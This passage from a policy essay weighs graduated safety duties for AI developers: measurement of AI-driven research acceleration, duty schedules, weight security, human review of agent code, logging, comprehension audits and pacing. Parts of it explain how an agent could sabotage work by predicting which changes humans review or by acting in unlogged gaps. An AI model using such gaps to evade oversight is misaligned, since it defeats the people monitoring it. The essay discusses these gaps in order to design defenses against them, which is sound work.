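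"45% of the full duty" has an obvious meaning for things that people can count, such as security staff, but not for a requirement to encrypt the model weights. The 2025 policy expected the ASL-3 security standard to take roughly 5–10% of employees. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees put 5% of them on security at the old rate of progress and 10% at three times that rate. At an estimated 1.9 times the old rate, the share would be 7.25%, or 290 people, and METR's interval would give a range of 250 to 380. A security manager could plan with that range, even though it is wide.

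All three rules also need to compare progress with a fixed past rate. If a company compared each year with the year before, and it doubled its pace and stayed there, it would score 2 in the first year and 1 in the next. Its duties would then disappear while it was still moving twice as fast as before. Anthropic avoids this by comparing against the fastest progress it saw over an extended period before AI contributed significantly.

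The choice of baseline also affects every level in the schedule. The 2025 policy estimated normal progress at roughly a 35-fold effective scale-up per year, while the current policy uses a 9-fold year in its worked example. An 81-fold year is double the normal rate under the 9-fold baseline, but only about 1.2 times under the 35-fold one. The older figure is higher partly because it included a threefold gain from post-training. A company could therefore change its duties a great deal by redefining a normal year, without changing the schedule.

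### Small errors and large errors

Graduated duties help most with small measurement errors near a threshold, as in the dispute over Anthropic's August report. If the true acceleration is 2.03 and the company measures 1.97, the linear rule sets its duty only 3 percentage points too low, and the banded rule sets the same duty for both figures.

Large measurement errors still matter under the linear rule. If the true figure is 2.8 and the company measures 1.5, the rule gives it 25% of the duty when it needs 90%. That is better than the step, which would give it none, but a company so far short of the safeguards it needs is in serious trouble under either rule, and only better measurement can fix this.

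The next table averages over errors of all sizes, assuming that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same spread as METR's interval. Each entry is the average gap, in percentage points, between the duty a company would apply and the duty the same rule would give if the company knew the true figure.

| Estimate | Step at 2 | Banded | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 37 | 9 | 12 |
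| 2.0 | 50 | 11 | 13 |
| 2.3 | 19 | 25 | 15 |

Bands do slightly better than the slope when the estimate is in the middle of a band, and clearly worse when it is on a boundary. The slope never does badly, but it is never exactly right either. The step does very badly for a company whose estimate is near 2 and well for one whose estimate is far from it. At an estimate of 1.2, for example, it would almost certainly give the correct answer, which is no duty.

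These figures only compare each rule with itself. They don't show whether a company at 1.9 should have 45% of the duty, 50% or none, because that depends on how the danger grows.

### When a step is the better rule

A slope makes sense if harm grows gradually. An AI system's opportunities to tamper with code probably grow this way, and the amount of human review can grow with them. The line can also curve. If the danger grew with the square of the distance from the old rate, a company at 1.9 would need only about 20% of the full duty (0.45 × 0.45), and most of the increase would come near the top.

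A step increase in duty makes more sense if the potential harm also jumps. The higher threshold of Clymer and colleagues marks one possible jump. Once a model can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities with little help, a stolen copy could become far more dangerous over the following year, whereas a thief who took an earlier model would get roughly the capabilities it had when stolen. If a developer could see this change coming, raising security by a few percent a month would make little sense.

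Whether a duty should increase gradually also depends on whether partial compliance helps. If a company keeps copies of a model on ten servers and secures only nine, it gets very little protection, because an attacker will target the tenth. A duty that works only when it is complete should take effect all at once, at a point specified in the schedule. By contrast, a company benefits from reviewing 45% of its agents' riskier actions, and benefits slightly more from reviewing 46%.

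Anthropic observed in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It was explaining why it wouldn't promise to define each new level of safeguards in advance, but the remark also supports the case for slopes. However, many safeguards, such as a new network, a new team or an outside audit, are either in place or not. Bands are a reasonable compromise between these all-or-nothing safeguards and a measured level that may rise smoothly. They are also easier for staff to follow than a percentage that changes with every new estimate.

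A company can use different rules for different duties. It could increase review continuously as the measurement rises, tighten access in bands, and set a single threshold for any duty that is all or nothing, including a hard stop above an otherwise gradual schedule. The drawback is that outsiders would have to check several rules instead of one, and a company could choose the most convenient rule for each duty.

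### Which estimate to use

The rules above need a single value of *x*, but METR's interval contains many. On the linear rule, the central estimate gives 45% of the duty and the upper end gives 90%. The choice of estimate can easily affect the duty more than the choice between bands and a slope.

The estimate at which a duty should start depends on which mistake is worse, lacking the duty when it is needed or having it needlessly. Suppose harm jumps at a true acceleration of 2 and the first mistake is four times as bad as the second. The duty is then worth applying whenever the chance of being past 2 exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. With METR's spread of errors, that happens at an estimate of about 1.75. If the first mistake is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5% and the duty should start at an estimate of about 1.54. In both cases, a company worried about a jump at 2 should set its step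 below 2.

The same reasoning applies when the duty rises gradually with the measurement. With a 4-to-1 ratio, the company would use the value that the true figure has only a 20% chance of exceeding. For METR's estimate, that value is about 2.17, which gives a duty of 59%. Someone still has to choose the ratio, largely by judging how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely the duty is to prevent it. Stating the ratio openly would at least show outsiders what the company had assumed.

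Using the upper end also encourages better measurement. If more data narrowed the interval from 1.5–2.8 to 1.7–2.1, the duty would fall from 90% to 55%. A company that wanted lighter duties would have a reason to run better tests and give evaluators more access. It would have no such reason if the duty were based on the central estimate, because a vague measurement would not raise its duty.

When measurement is poor, the upper end can be so high that a company faces nearly the full duty regardless of what it does. This is much less of a problem on a slope than with a single line. The company in the earlier example had a central estimate of 1.33 and an upper end of about 2, so the linear rule would impose half the duty instead of all of it.

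If their errors are independent, averaging four estimates halves the error. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all four share, such as a badly chosen baseline, and it lags when the true figure is rising. A company that measured 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 in successive quarters would average 1.6 and apply 30% of the duty, when it would apply 45% using only its latest estimate. A slope fitted to a year of model scores is already out of date, and averaging adds to the delay.

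### Whether duties can fall

A schedule also needs a rule for when estimates go down, as they sometimes will. With a boundary at 2.3, successive estimates of 2.25, 2.35, 2.28 and 2.33 would switch half the duties on, off and on again within a year, which would make a security team impossible to run.

The usual engineering solution is to set the threshold for lowering duties below the threshold for raising them, as a thermostat does. A company might take on the higher duties at 2.3 and drop them only after two consecutive estimates below 2. If the true figure stayed at 2.3, a single estimate would fall below 2 about 19% of the time, given METR's spread. Two consecutive estimates would both fall below 2 less than 4% of the time if their errors were independent. If the duty follows a slope, a company could leave it unchanged until the rule called for a change of at least 10 percentage points.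 It makes sense to allow quick increases and require confirmation only for decreases, because keeping unnecessary safeguards for a few months is usually a smaller mistake than going without necessary ones for as long.

Under a ratchet, duties could never fall, so a company would gain nothing by arguing for a lower number after the fact. But duties would then follow the highest estimate ever made, which keeps climbing with noisy measurements even if the true value stays the same. Suppose a company's true acceleration stays at 1.9 for two years and it publishes eight quarterly estimates with METR's spread of errors. The highest will typically be around 2.4, so measurement error alone will have raised the linear duty from 45% to about 69%.

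Whether a duty can safely be reduced also depends on what it protects. A company that slows from twice the old rate of progress to 1.2 times still has the models it built while moving fast, and they are just as worth stealing. Security duties should therefore depend on the strongest model the company holds, and a slowdown shouldn't reduce them. Human oversight should depend on how much work AI does, which could stay high during a slowdown. Frequent testing and reporting are meant to keep up with change, so a company can reasonably do less of them when less is changing.

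Competition is the most controversial ground for lowering a duty. The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk publicly and press the US government for regulation. In a scheme with many levels, an exception like this needs tight limits. Otherwise the duties at every level would depend on the least careful developer, and the company's own measurements would hardly matter.

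### Duties that take months to build

A company that starts building a safeguard on the day it becomes necessary will be late. Suppose a laboratory's acceleration is now 1.9 and rises by 0.1 a month, and a duty takes six months to put in place. If the company builds what the linear rule asks for today, it will have 45% of the duty in six months' time, when the rule asks for 75%. It should instead apply the rule to the level it expects at the end:

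*D* = (1.9 + 6 × 0.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

If the 1.9 is a slope fitted to the past year's scores, it is also about six months out of date. The current figure would be 2.5, and by the time the duty was ready it would be 3.1, which calls for the full duty.

Long preparation makes the problem much worse. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If acceleration rises by 0.1 a month, it goes from 1 to 3 in 20 months. A company that waited to measure any acceleration before it started preparing would reach the top of the scale before it finished a two-year project. No schedule based on current measurements can trigger such a duty early enough, however many levels it has.

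Anthropic's 2025 policy required informal forecasts of how much a model's test results might improve before the next full round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective computing power until the stronger safeguards were in place. The current policy counts a doubling that Anthropic "expects" as well as one it observes.

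Forecasts are less reliable than measurements. A straight-line forecast is simple and hard for a company to skew in its own favor, but it fails if the trend changes. Cotra argues that acceleration could compound very quickly, because better models speed up the development of still better ones, and that a naive extrapolation of the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year. A straight line would be far too low if that is even roughly right, and too high if the gains run out.

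One way to limit the damage is to separate building a safeguard from switching it on. A forecast could determine when a company must hire people, order equipment and write software, and a measurement could then determine when the safeguard has to operate. If the forecast is too high, the company has some equipment it doesn't need yet but hasn't slowed its research. This works less well for safeguards whose main cost is building them.

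### Taxes with notches and kinks

So far the errors in the estimates have been honest. But the company that makes the estimate also bears the duty, so it can gain from a low number, and the shape of the rule affects how much. Tax economists have studied a similar problem. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research on two features of tax schedules. A notch is a point where the total tax owed jumps, and a kink is a point where only the rate on additional income changes. Both give people a reason to bunch at or just below the threshold.

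Suppose people pay 10% tax on incomes up to $50,000. With a notch, anyone who earns more pays 20% on their whole income. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but someone who earns $50,001 keeps only about $40,001. A person has to earn $56,250 to keep $45,000 again, so hardly anyone would choose an income between $50,000 and $56,250. With a kink, the 20% rate applies only to income above $50,000. The next dollar still leaves the earner 80 cents better off, so people have only a mild reason to stop at $50,000. Method Atlas, a teaching site on research methods, likewise describes the incentive to bunch as much stronger at a notch.

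This research started with taxes but has spread to other areas, and it covers organizations as well as individuals. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, for example, applies the method to charities. Nobody has tested it on AI developers, but the comparison is useful because a step at 2 is a large notch, a banded rule is a series of smaller notches, and a linear rule has only a kink at each end.

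Suppose the full duty costs a company $100 million. Understating acceleration also has costs, such as the risk of being discovered or of losing staff who object, and these grow with the size of the understatement. Suppose understating by *m* costs $250 million × *m*², so a shift of 0.1 costs $2.5 million and a shift of 0.2 costs $10 million. A company that cares only about money will then behave as follows, where the averages assume that companies' true figures are spread evenly between 1 and 3.

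| Rule | True figures that a company would understate | Average understatement | Average duty avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 2 | 2 to 2.63 | 0.1 | 32% |
| Banded | 1.5 to 1.95, and 2.3 to 2.75 | 0.1 | 22% |
| Linear | Everything above 1 | 0.1 | 5% |

On average, the imaginary company understates its figure by the same amount under all three rules. Graduation spreads the understatement over the whole scale, where each instance does much less harm. With a true figure of 2.6, the company would report just under 2 if the rule were a step and avoid the entire duty, but on the slope it would report 2.5 and avoid 5% of the duty.

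The result depends on small understatements being nearly free, which is probably wrong for many companies. Deliberately writing down even a slightly false number is uncomfortable. On the slope, understating by 0.1 saves $5 million of duty and costs $2.5 million, for a gain of $2.5 million. If any deliberate understatement had an extra fixed cost of $5 million, no company on the slope would understate, but under the step, companies with true figures up to about 2.62 still would.

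Notches also have an advantage. A taxpayer can stay below one by earning less, and a developer can stay below one by actually progressing more slowly. If the threshold marks a real danger, that slowdown is good, and a large jump in duties encourages it more strongly than a slope does. With a slope, each additional bit of acceleration adds only slightly to a developer's duties, which a company in a race may accept.

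Detection is hard under either rule. Economists find bunching by checking whether too many taxpayers have incomes just under the threshold. There are too few frontier developers to do this, and one estimate of 1.97 is not evidence of bunching. A series of estimates from one company that rose to 1.99 and stayed there would be more suspicious. On a slope there would be no such pattern, because a company that always reported 0.1 too little would produce an ordinary-looking trend.

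## Security and human oversight that rise by degrees

Human review is among the easiest duties to raise by degrees, and security against foreign intelligence services is among the hardest.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the five security levels that people usually use to judge how well a company protects its model weights. Each level is based on the attackers that a company could expect to stop. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report.

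| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes the weights hard to copy | 2 |
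| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so level 4 includes everything in levels 1 to 3. Experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

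Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly level 4 security once AI can automate research or has dramatically accelerated it. Even a team backed by a leading state should be unlikely to steal the model weights under that level of security. Anthropic also wants protection against malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive. The level of security required depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so an agreement that covered more countries could lower it.

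Level 4 may be too low for this purpose. It defends against the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year. A model that can do AI research by itself would be an obvious target for one of the few operations that a state treats as a top priority, and defending against those requires level 5. RAND thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to get there, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of requirements.

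### Why partial security buys so little

An attacker needs only one way in. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack, such as malicious software, does not make up for a gap elsewhere, such as poor physical security. A company that adopts only half the measures in level 4 may therefore be no better protected against a state's hackers than a company at level 3, despite having spent more.

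Layers of security are an apparent exception, because a company can add them one at a time. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But for an attacker with a 90% chance at each layer, the figures are 81%, 66% and 43%. The early layers do least against the strongest attackers, and no number of layers will stop an insider who has permission to pass through all of them.

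RAND also expects some high-security measures to take years to build. It advises companies that need to reach several levels quickly to start on the slowest parts of the higher levels while they finish the lower ones.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how far security can lag behind AI progress. As of October 19, 2026, the company aimed to harden its internal systems by July 1, 2027, completing only a strong majority of the improvements on its list by then. That deadline fell almost eight months after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. At twice the previous pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it used to in about 15 months.

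Anthropic has also studied more drastic measures. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its key workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had not concentrated on equally strong physical protection, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

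Delay matters more for theft than for most other problems, because a company can't get back a stolen model. A thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it without restrictions. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

### The parts of security that can grow

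A lab can shorten the list of people with access to the weights one name at a time. If, for example, each person on the list had a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, a list of 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of at least one such case in a year. The chance would fall to 26% with 300 people and 3% with 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a list in the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. Better software can ease this conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

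Compartments can also get narrower over time. They matter especially for research methods, which are harder to secure than model weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends limiting who knows a complete method and separating areas of research more strictly over time. But its top two security levels may require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication, some of which could take years to prepare.

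The same compartments can limit AI agents. An agent that improves data processing does not obviously need to see the code that monitors agents, and Anthropic recommends compartments partly to reduce models' opportunities for sabotage. A company could therefore narrow access for both people and agents as automation rises. Isolated storage, secure hardware and control over every copy of the weights, however, need to be complete before the company trains the model that requires them, so a schedule should use forecasts to set when work on them starts.

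### Reviewing more when there is more to review

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and making each decision more consequential. It can also narrow the gap, since agents leave more detailed records than people do and can take over routine tasks, leaving researchers more time to check. Oversight duties should close any gap that remains.

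The simplest such duty is to have people review a certain share of AI-written changes. The share can rise by any amount, but the time required also depends on the number of changes. A laboratory that merges 1,000 changes a week and spends 20 minutes reviewing each needs 333 hours of review a week, or about eight full-time reviewers. If output rises eightfold, as merged code per engineer has at Anthropic, reviewing everything takes 2,667 hours a week, or about 67 reviewers. If the laboratory still has only eight reviewers, they can review about one in eight changes.

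Sorting changes by risk greatly reduces the time this takes. If a tenth of the 8,000 changes affect training, monitoring or the agents' own permissions, people could review all 800 of those and a random 5% of the remaining 7,200, which is 360. The work would take 387 hours, only slightly more than before. As automation rose, the company could put more kinds of change in the high-risk group or review more than 5% of the rest. The sample has to be random, because an agent that could predict which changes people would read could put its sabotage in the others.

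Limits on unsupervised work can be just as fine-grained. A company could shorten the time agents can run without a check from eight hours to four, or lower the amount of computing power they can use without approval. Tighter limits also reduce measured automation, because an agent that must wait for approval works less independently. The company should not treat that drop as a reason to relax the limits.

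### What has happened to review in open-source projects

Public software projects suggest what happens when output rises and nobody sets a minimum for review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

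They looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. That volume suggests heavy automation, but not necessarily AI.

| Measure | Type of change | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged changes that another person reviewed | No detected AI | 77% | 79% |
| | Detected AI | None detected | 71% |
| | High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
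| Human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code | No detected AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| | Detected AI | None detected | 1.4 |
| | High-volume accounts | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Among reviewed changes without detected AI, comments per line fell 54%, partly because the changes got longer. Their average length grew from about 370 lines to 600, giving reviewers much more to understand in each change. Comments per change fell 24%, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Changes with detected AI averaged almost the same number, about 1.11.

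The review rates are less alarming than they look. The gap between changes with and without detected AI disappears when projects are weighted by active contributors instead of by volume of changes. Among repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of the changes from high-volume accounts in June 2026, so a change in the mix of projects explains much of the fall to 20%. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them. AI companies may also review their private code differently.

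Even so, the data show how a rule about review could fail. Most of these projects would have met a requirement that another person review 75% of changes, even though reviewers' comments per line had fallen by more than half.

### Logging everything

Activity logs are useful even if nobody reads each change as it is made. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new monitoring for the company's riskiest tests and training environments. It also describes extending offline monitoring, which does not act in real time, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Covering most of this use rather than all of it implies that coverage can grow in steps.

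Anthropic's larger goal is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, which it wants to approach by January 1, 2027. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior, security threats, and training data or methods that conflict with Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how the model should behave.

Partial logging works much better against accidents than against sabotage. If logs cover 80% of agents' work, they should contain about 80% of the careless mistakes. But an employee or agent who knows which 20% isn't logged can do something harmful there. The last part of the coverage may therefore matter more than any earlier part, and a lot depends on what the company counts as "critical".

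A company should therefore record nearly everything from early on, including work that looks unimportant. It can then increase the analysis gradually, with more frequent searches, more human follow-up and closer attention to the agents with the widest access.

Anthropic has also stopped routinely inspecting a representative sample of its post-training data for conflicts with the constitution, because the inspections found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun on another sample also found nothing. Stopping the routine check is reasonable for common problems, but a clean sample is weak evidence that nobody has deliberately planted a few examples.

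### Audits of what people understand

A company could review most changes and log every action while its staff gradually lost track of how their own systems worked. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who admits to barely looking at raw code anymore. They also cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a programming library with AI's help understood it less well.

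Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors. No AI company is known to use them. Each audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method, which may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

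The auditors need about as much technical knowledge as the staff and would work inside the company for months. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in output with fewer review comments. They study the code, plans and results before telling the team about the audit. They then meet the team at short notice, so that it can't spend a few days learning what it should have known when it approved the work.

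The meeting resembles an oral thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze the work or produce answers. At least one contributor must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code's behavior and the process behind the work. For findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. Contributors don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

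| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or knowledge that left with a departing colleague | A deadline for closing the gap, with a manager responsible, and a follow-up check |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important part, or a pattern of smaller ones | No release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem |
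| Unable to assess | The meeting did not happen in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it does |

The consequences escalate if a unit fails repeatedly or the failure affects a critical system. The unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases and adopt extra safeguards. If failures are widespread, the company must also revise its safety framework and research processes. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals should face no discipline or poor performance ratings, since people who fear punishment have more reason to bluff.

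A fictional example, which Bodkin and colleagues edited from a draft by Claude, shows what an audit might catch. A team has built a tool that runs many training experiments, scores them and passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, colleagues reviewed every change, and all the automatic tests passed. The team lead explains the design well and says that the tool ignores experiments that stop early. But the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so the tool could select a model from a failed experiment. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

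### How many audits a company needs

The number of audits follows from simple probability. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For the chance of finding at least one failure to be *p* or higher:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

For a 99% chance when a quarter of contributions would fail:

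*n* ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01, which rounds up to 17 audits.

When only a twentieth would fail, the result is 89.8, or 90 audits.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of contributions, so a laboratory that makes 10,000 in a quarter needs no more audits to detect a general loss of understanding than one that makes 1,000. This is a great advantage when agents can increase output much faster than anyone can train auditors.

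Random audits miss most bad contributions unless the laboratory audits most of its work. If 5% of 1,000 contributions are bad, 90 random audits find an average of 4.5 of the 50 bad ones. If 5% of 10,000 are bad, 90 audits still find an average of only 4.5, out of 500. To find nine in ten, the laboratory would have to audit about 900 contributions in the first case and 9,000 in the second. Random audits are therefore a poor defense against a single act of sabotage, and the laboratory still needs review, monitoring and restricted access for that.

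Audits also deter less as the number of contributions grows. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to study their work more carefully if they might have to explain it. But with 17 audits, each contribution has a 1.7% chance of selection if there are 1,000 and a 0.17% chance if there are 10,000, so teams might reasonably stop worrying about being audited.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If half the teams that should fail fool the auditors, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and auditors need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of detection.

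A single failure doesn't prove that the problem is widespread. In 17 audits, a laboratory where only 5% of contributions would fail still has a 58% chance of at least one failure. Its chance of three or more failures is about 5%, compared with 84% for a laboratory where 25% of contributions would fail. This supports escalating the consequences, from holding up the affected work after one failure to restricting the whole research organization after three in a quarter.

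A company can also raise the number of audits by degrees, because it can tolerate fewer failures as agents gain independence. This is a better reason to add audits than the growing volume of work. In a hypothetical schedule, a company might do 17 audits every three months while AI leads less than a quarter of the work, 44 while it leads between a quarter and half, and 90 once it leads more than half. The company would then have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rates were 25%, 10% and 5% respectively.

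Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to set up access and train the auditors. At the same rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors and 600 hours of staff time. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but qualified auditors who don't depend on the company for their income may be hard to find.

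### A fixed standard of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues want the same standard of understanding in every audit, regardless of who conducts it or how much access they have. They argue that metrics of automation don't show how much automation is too much. A comprehension audit gives a more direct answer, because approval is meaningless if the approver doesn't understand the work.

This conflicts with the idea that every duty should change with measured automation. A company could require its staff to understand more or less as automation rises, but neither option is attractive. A rising standard would be most lenient when people still did most of the work and could explain it easily. A standard that fell because AI had taken over the reviewing would leave staff understanding least when agents had the most freedom.

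A fixed standard also becomes more demanding as automation increases, even if nobody adjusts the standard or can measure automation well. A team whose agents produce eight times as much must study far more to give equally good answers. A dispute like the one over 1.97 would not change what the team has to know.

But the standard depends partly on auditors' judgment about which parts are important and which gaps are serious, and they could become more lenient when a failure would delay a major release. The proposed pilot would test this by having auditors grade separately, with a target of 90% agreement. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature and untried in practice.

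Understanding also doesn't guarantee good research or safety. In another of the fictional cases, an engineer dismisses a strange test result for a poor reason but passes the audit because they can explain what happened and what remains unknown. A team could understand its training code perfectly and still produce a model with dangerous goals, since the audits don't require anyone to explain how a model works internally. Tests of the models and restrictions on agents have to cover those dangers.

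A fixed standard seems right for how well people must understand the work, while the number of audits and the consequences of failure can vary. The standard will be hardest to keep if agents produce important work faster than people can learn to explain it. Research could then go only as fast as its human supervisors learned, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues would keep this limit until somebody makes a strong case that AI can improve itself safely with less human oversight.

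## Pausing and slowing development without a single trigger

Most graduated duties let a company keep developing AI as long as it is willing to pay for them. Under the linear rule in the earlier example, the duty reaches its full level at three times the old rate of progress, and a company that went on to five or ten times would owe nothing more. Letting the duty keep rising at the same slope would not change much. If the duty cost $100 million at three times the old rate, each further increase of 0.1 times the old rate would add $5 million, and a company in a close race would probably pay that each time.

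When a company has no fixed point at which it will stop, outsiders can tell little about when it would, which is a serious objection to graduated safeguards. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell how close the company is to believing that.

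### What a fixed stop is for

A developer will probably find it hardest to stop when stopping matters most. It may have an unusually capable model half trained and a rival a few weeks behind, and its managers will have a strong incentive to think the evidence is weaker than it looks. A pause trigger lets the developer decide earlier, before anyone knows which model the decision will affect. OpenAI's fivefold criterion does this, however late it takes effect. Under graduated safeguards, managers decide again every quarter, and the easiest decision is always to accept slightly stricter duties and continue.

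A fixed line can also help rivals coordinate. Suppose two companies would each stop if the other did. If both have published the same line, each knows when the other should stop and can look for signs that it has. Under graduated safeguards, one company might have 45% of its duties in place and the other 60% of a different list, and no one could tell from those figures whether either had slowed down. Governments, too, can prepare an inspection or a diplomatic offer more easily for a stated condition than for a gradual rise.

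The companies would need to share a measurement as well as a threshold. With errors as large as METR's, two independent estimates of the same true figure would fall on opposite sides of the threshold half the time if the figure were exactly at the threshold, and 22% of the time if it were 1.2 times the threshold.

A breach of a fixed limit is also easy to see. If a company keeps training past its published limit, it has broken a promise, and its employees can name the date. A partial shortfall is harder to recognize as a breach, because a company with 40% of a duty in place when it should have 50% just looks behind schedule.

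A promise to stop at a threshold depends on the threshold staying fixed. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 before announcing that it had met the threshold. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, finds it hard to believe any company that promises to stop once the situation becomes dangerous. Westover thinks a company that slows down now gives much better evidence of its intentions because it is already making the sacrifice. A developer could make a promise to stop later more credible by giving an outside body a veto over changes to it, or by delaying any loosening of its terms by six months. Either measure would rule out a quiet rewording, though neither would bind a company that was ready to break its word openly.

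### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Almost all favored transparency measures.

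A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk of runaway self-improvement. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model might reach it without speeding up research much, or speed up research without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows exactly how to test for it. Anthropic's policies have used both types of threshold, first a checkpoint made of software tasks and now a doubling in the rate of progress.

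Participants also worried about enforcement and timing. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. A threshold could come too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. Another company researcher suspected that AI would cross any threshold set for the near future without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly.

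A former frontier-company researcher defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule leaves less room for argument than a sophisticated judgment. Even so, five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and often said so unprompted. They wanted measures such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

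Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the split is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. The interviews also took place before agents did most of the coding at the leading companies. The trouble Anthropic had with its threshold in 2026 supports the doubts. But they concern where to set a threshold, and somebody must still decide whether to stop after a report that research is accelerating dangerously.

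### Minimum shares of computing power

Several proposals aim to slow AI development gradually, which their supporters call pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, in contrast to a pause that might end with everyone worse off. But Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

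*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026, proposes a pause only as a stopgap. After that, the government might require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. The group was confident that strict pacing should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but its members disagreed about whether to start immediately.

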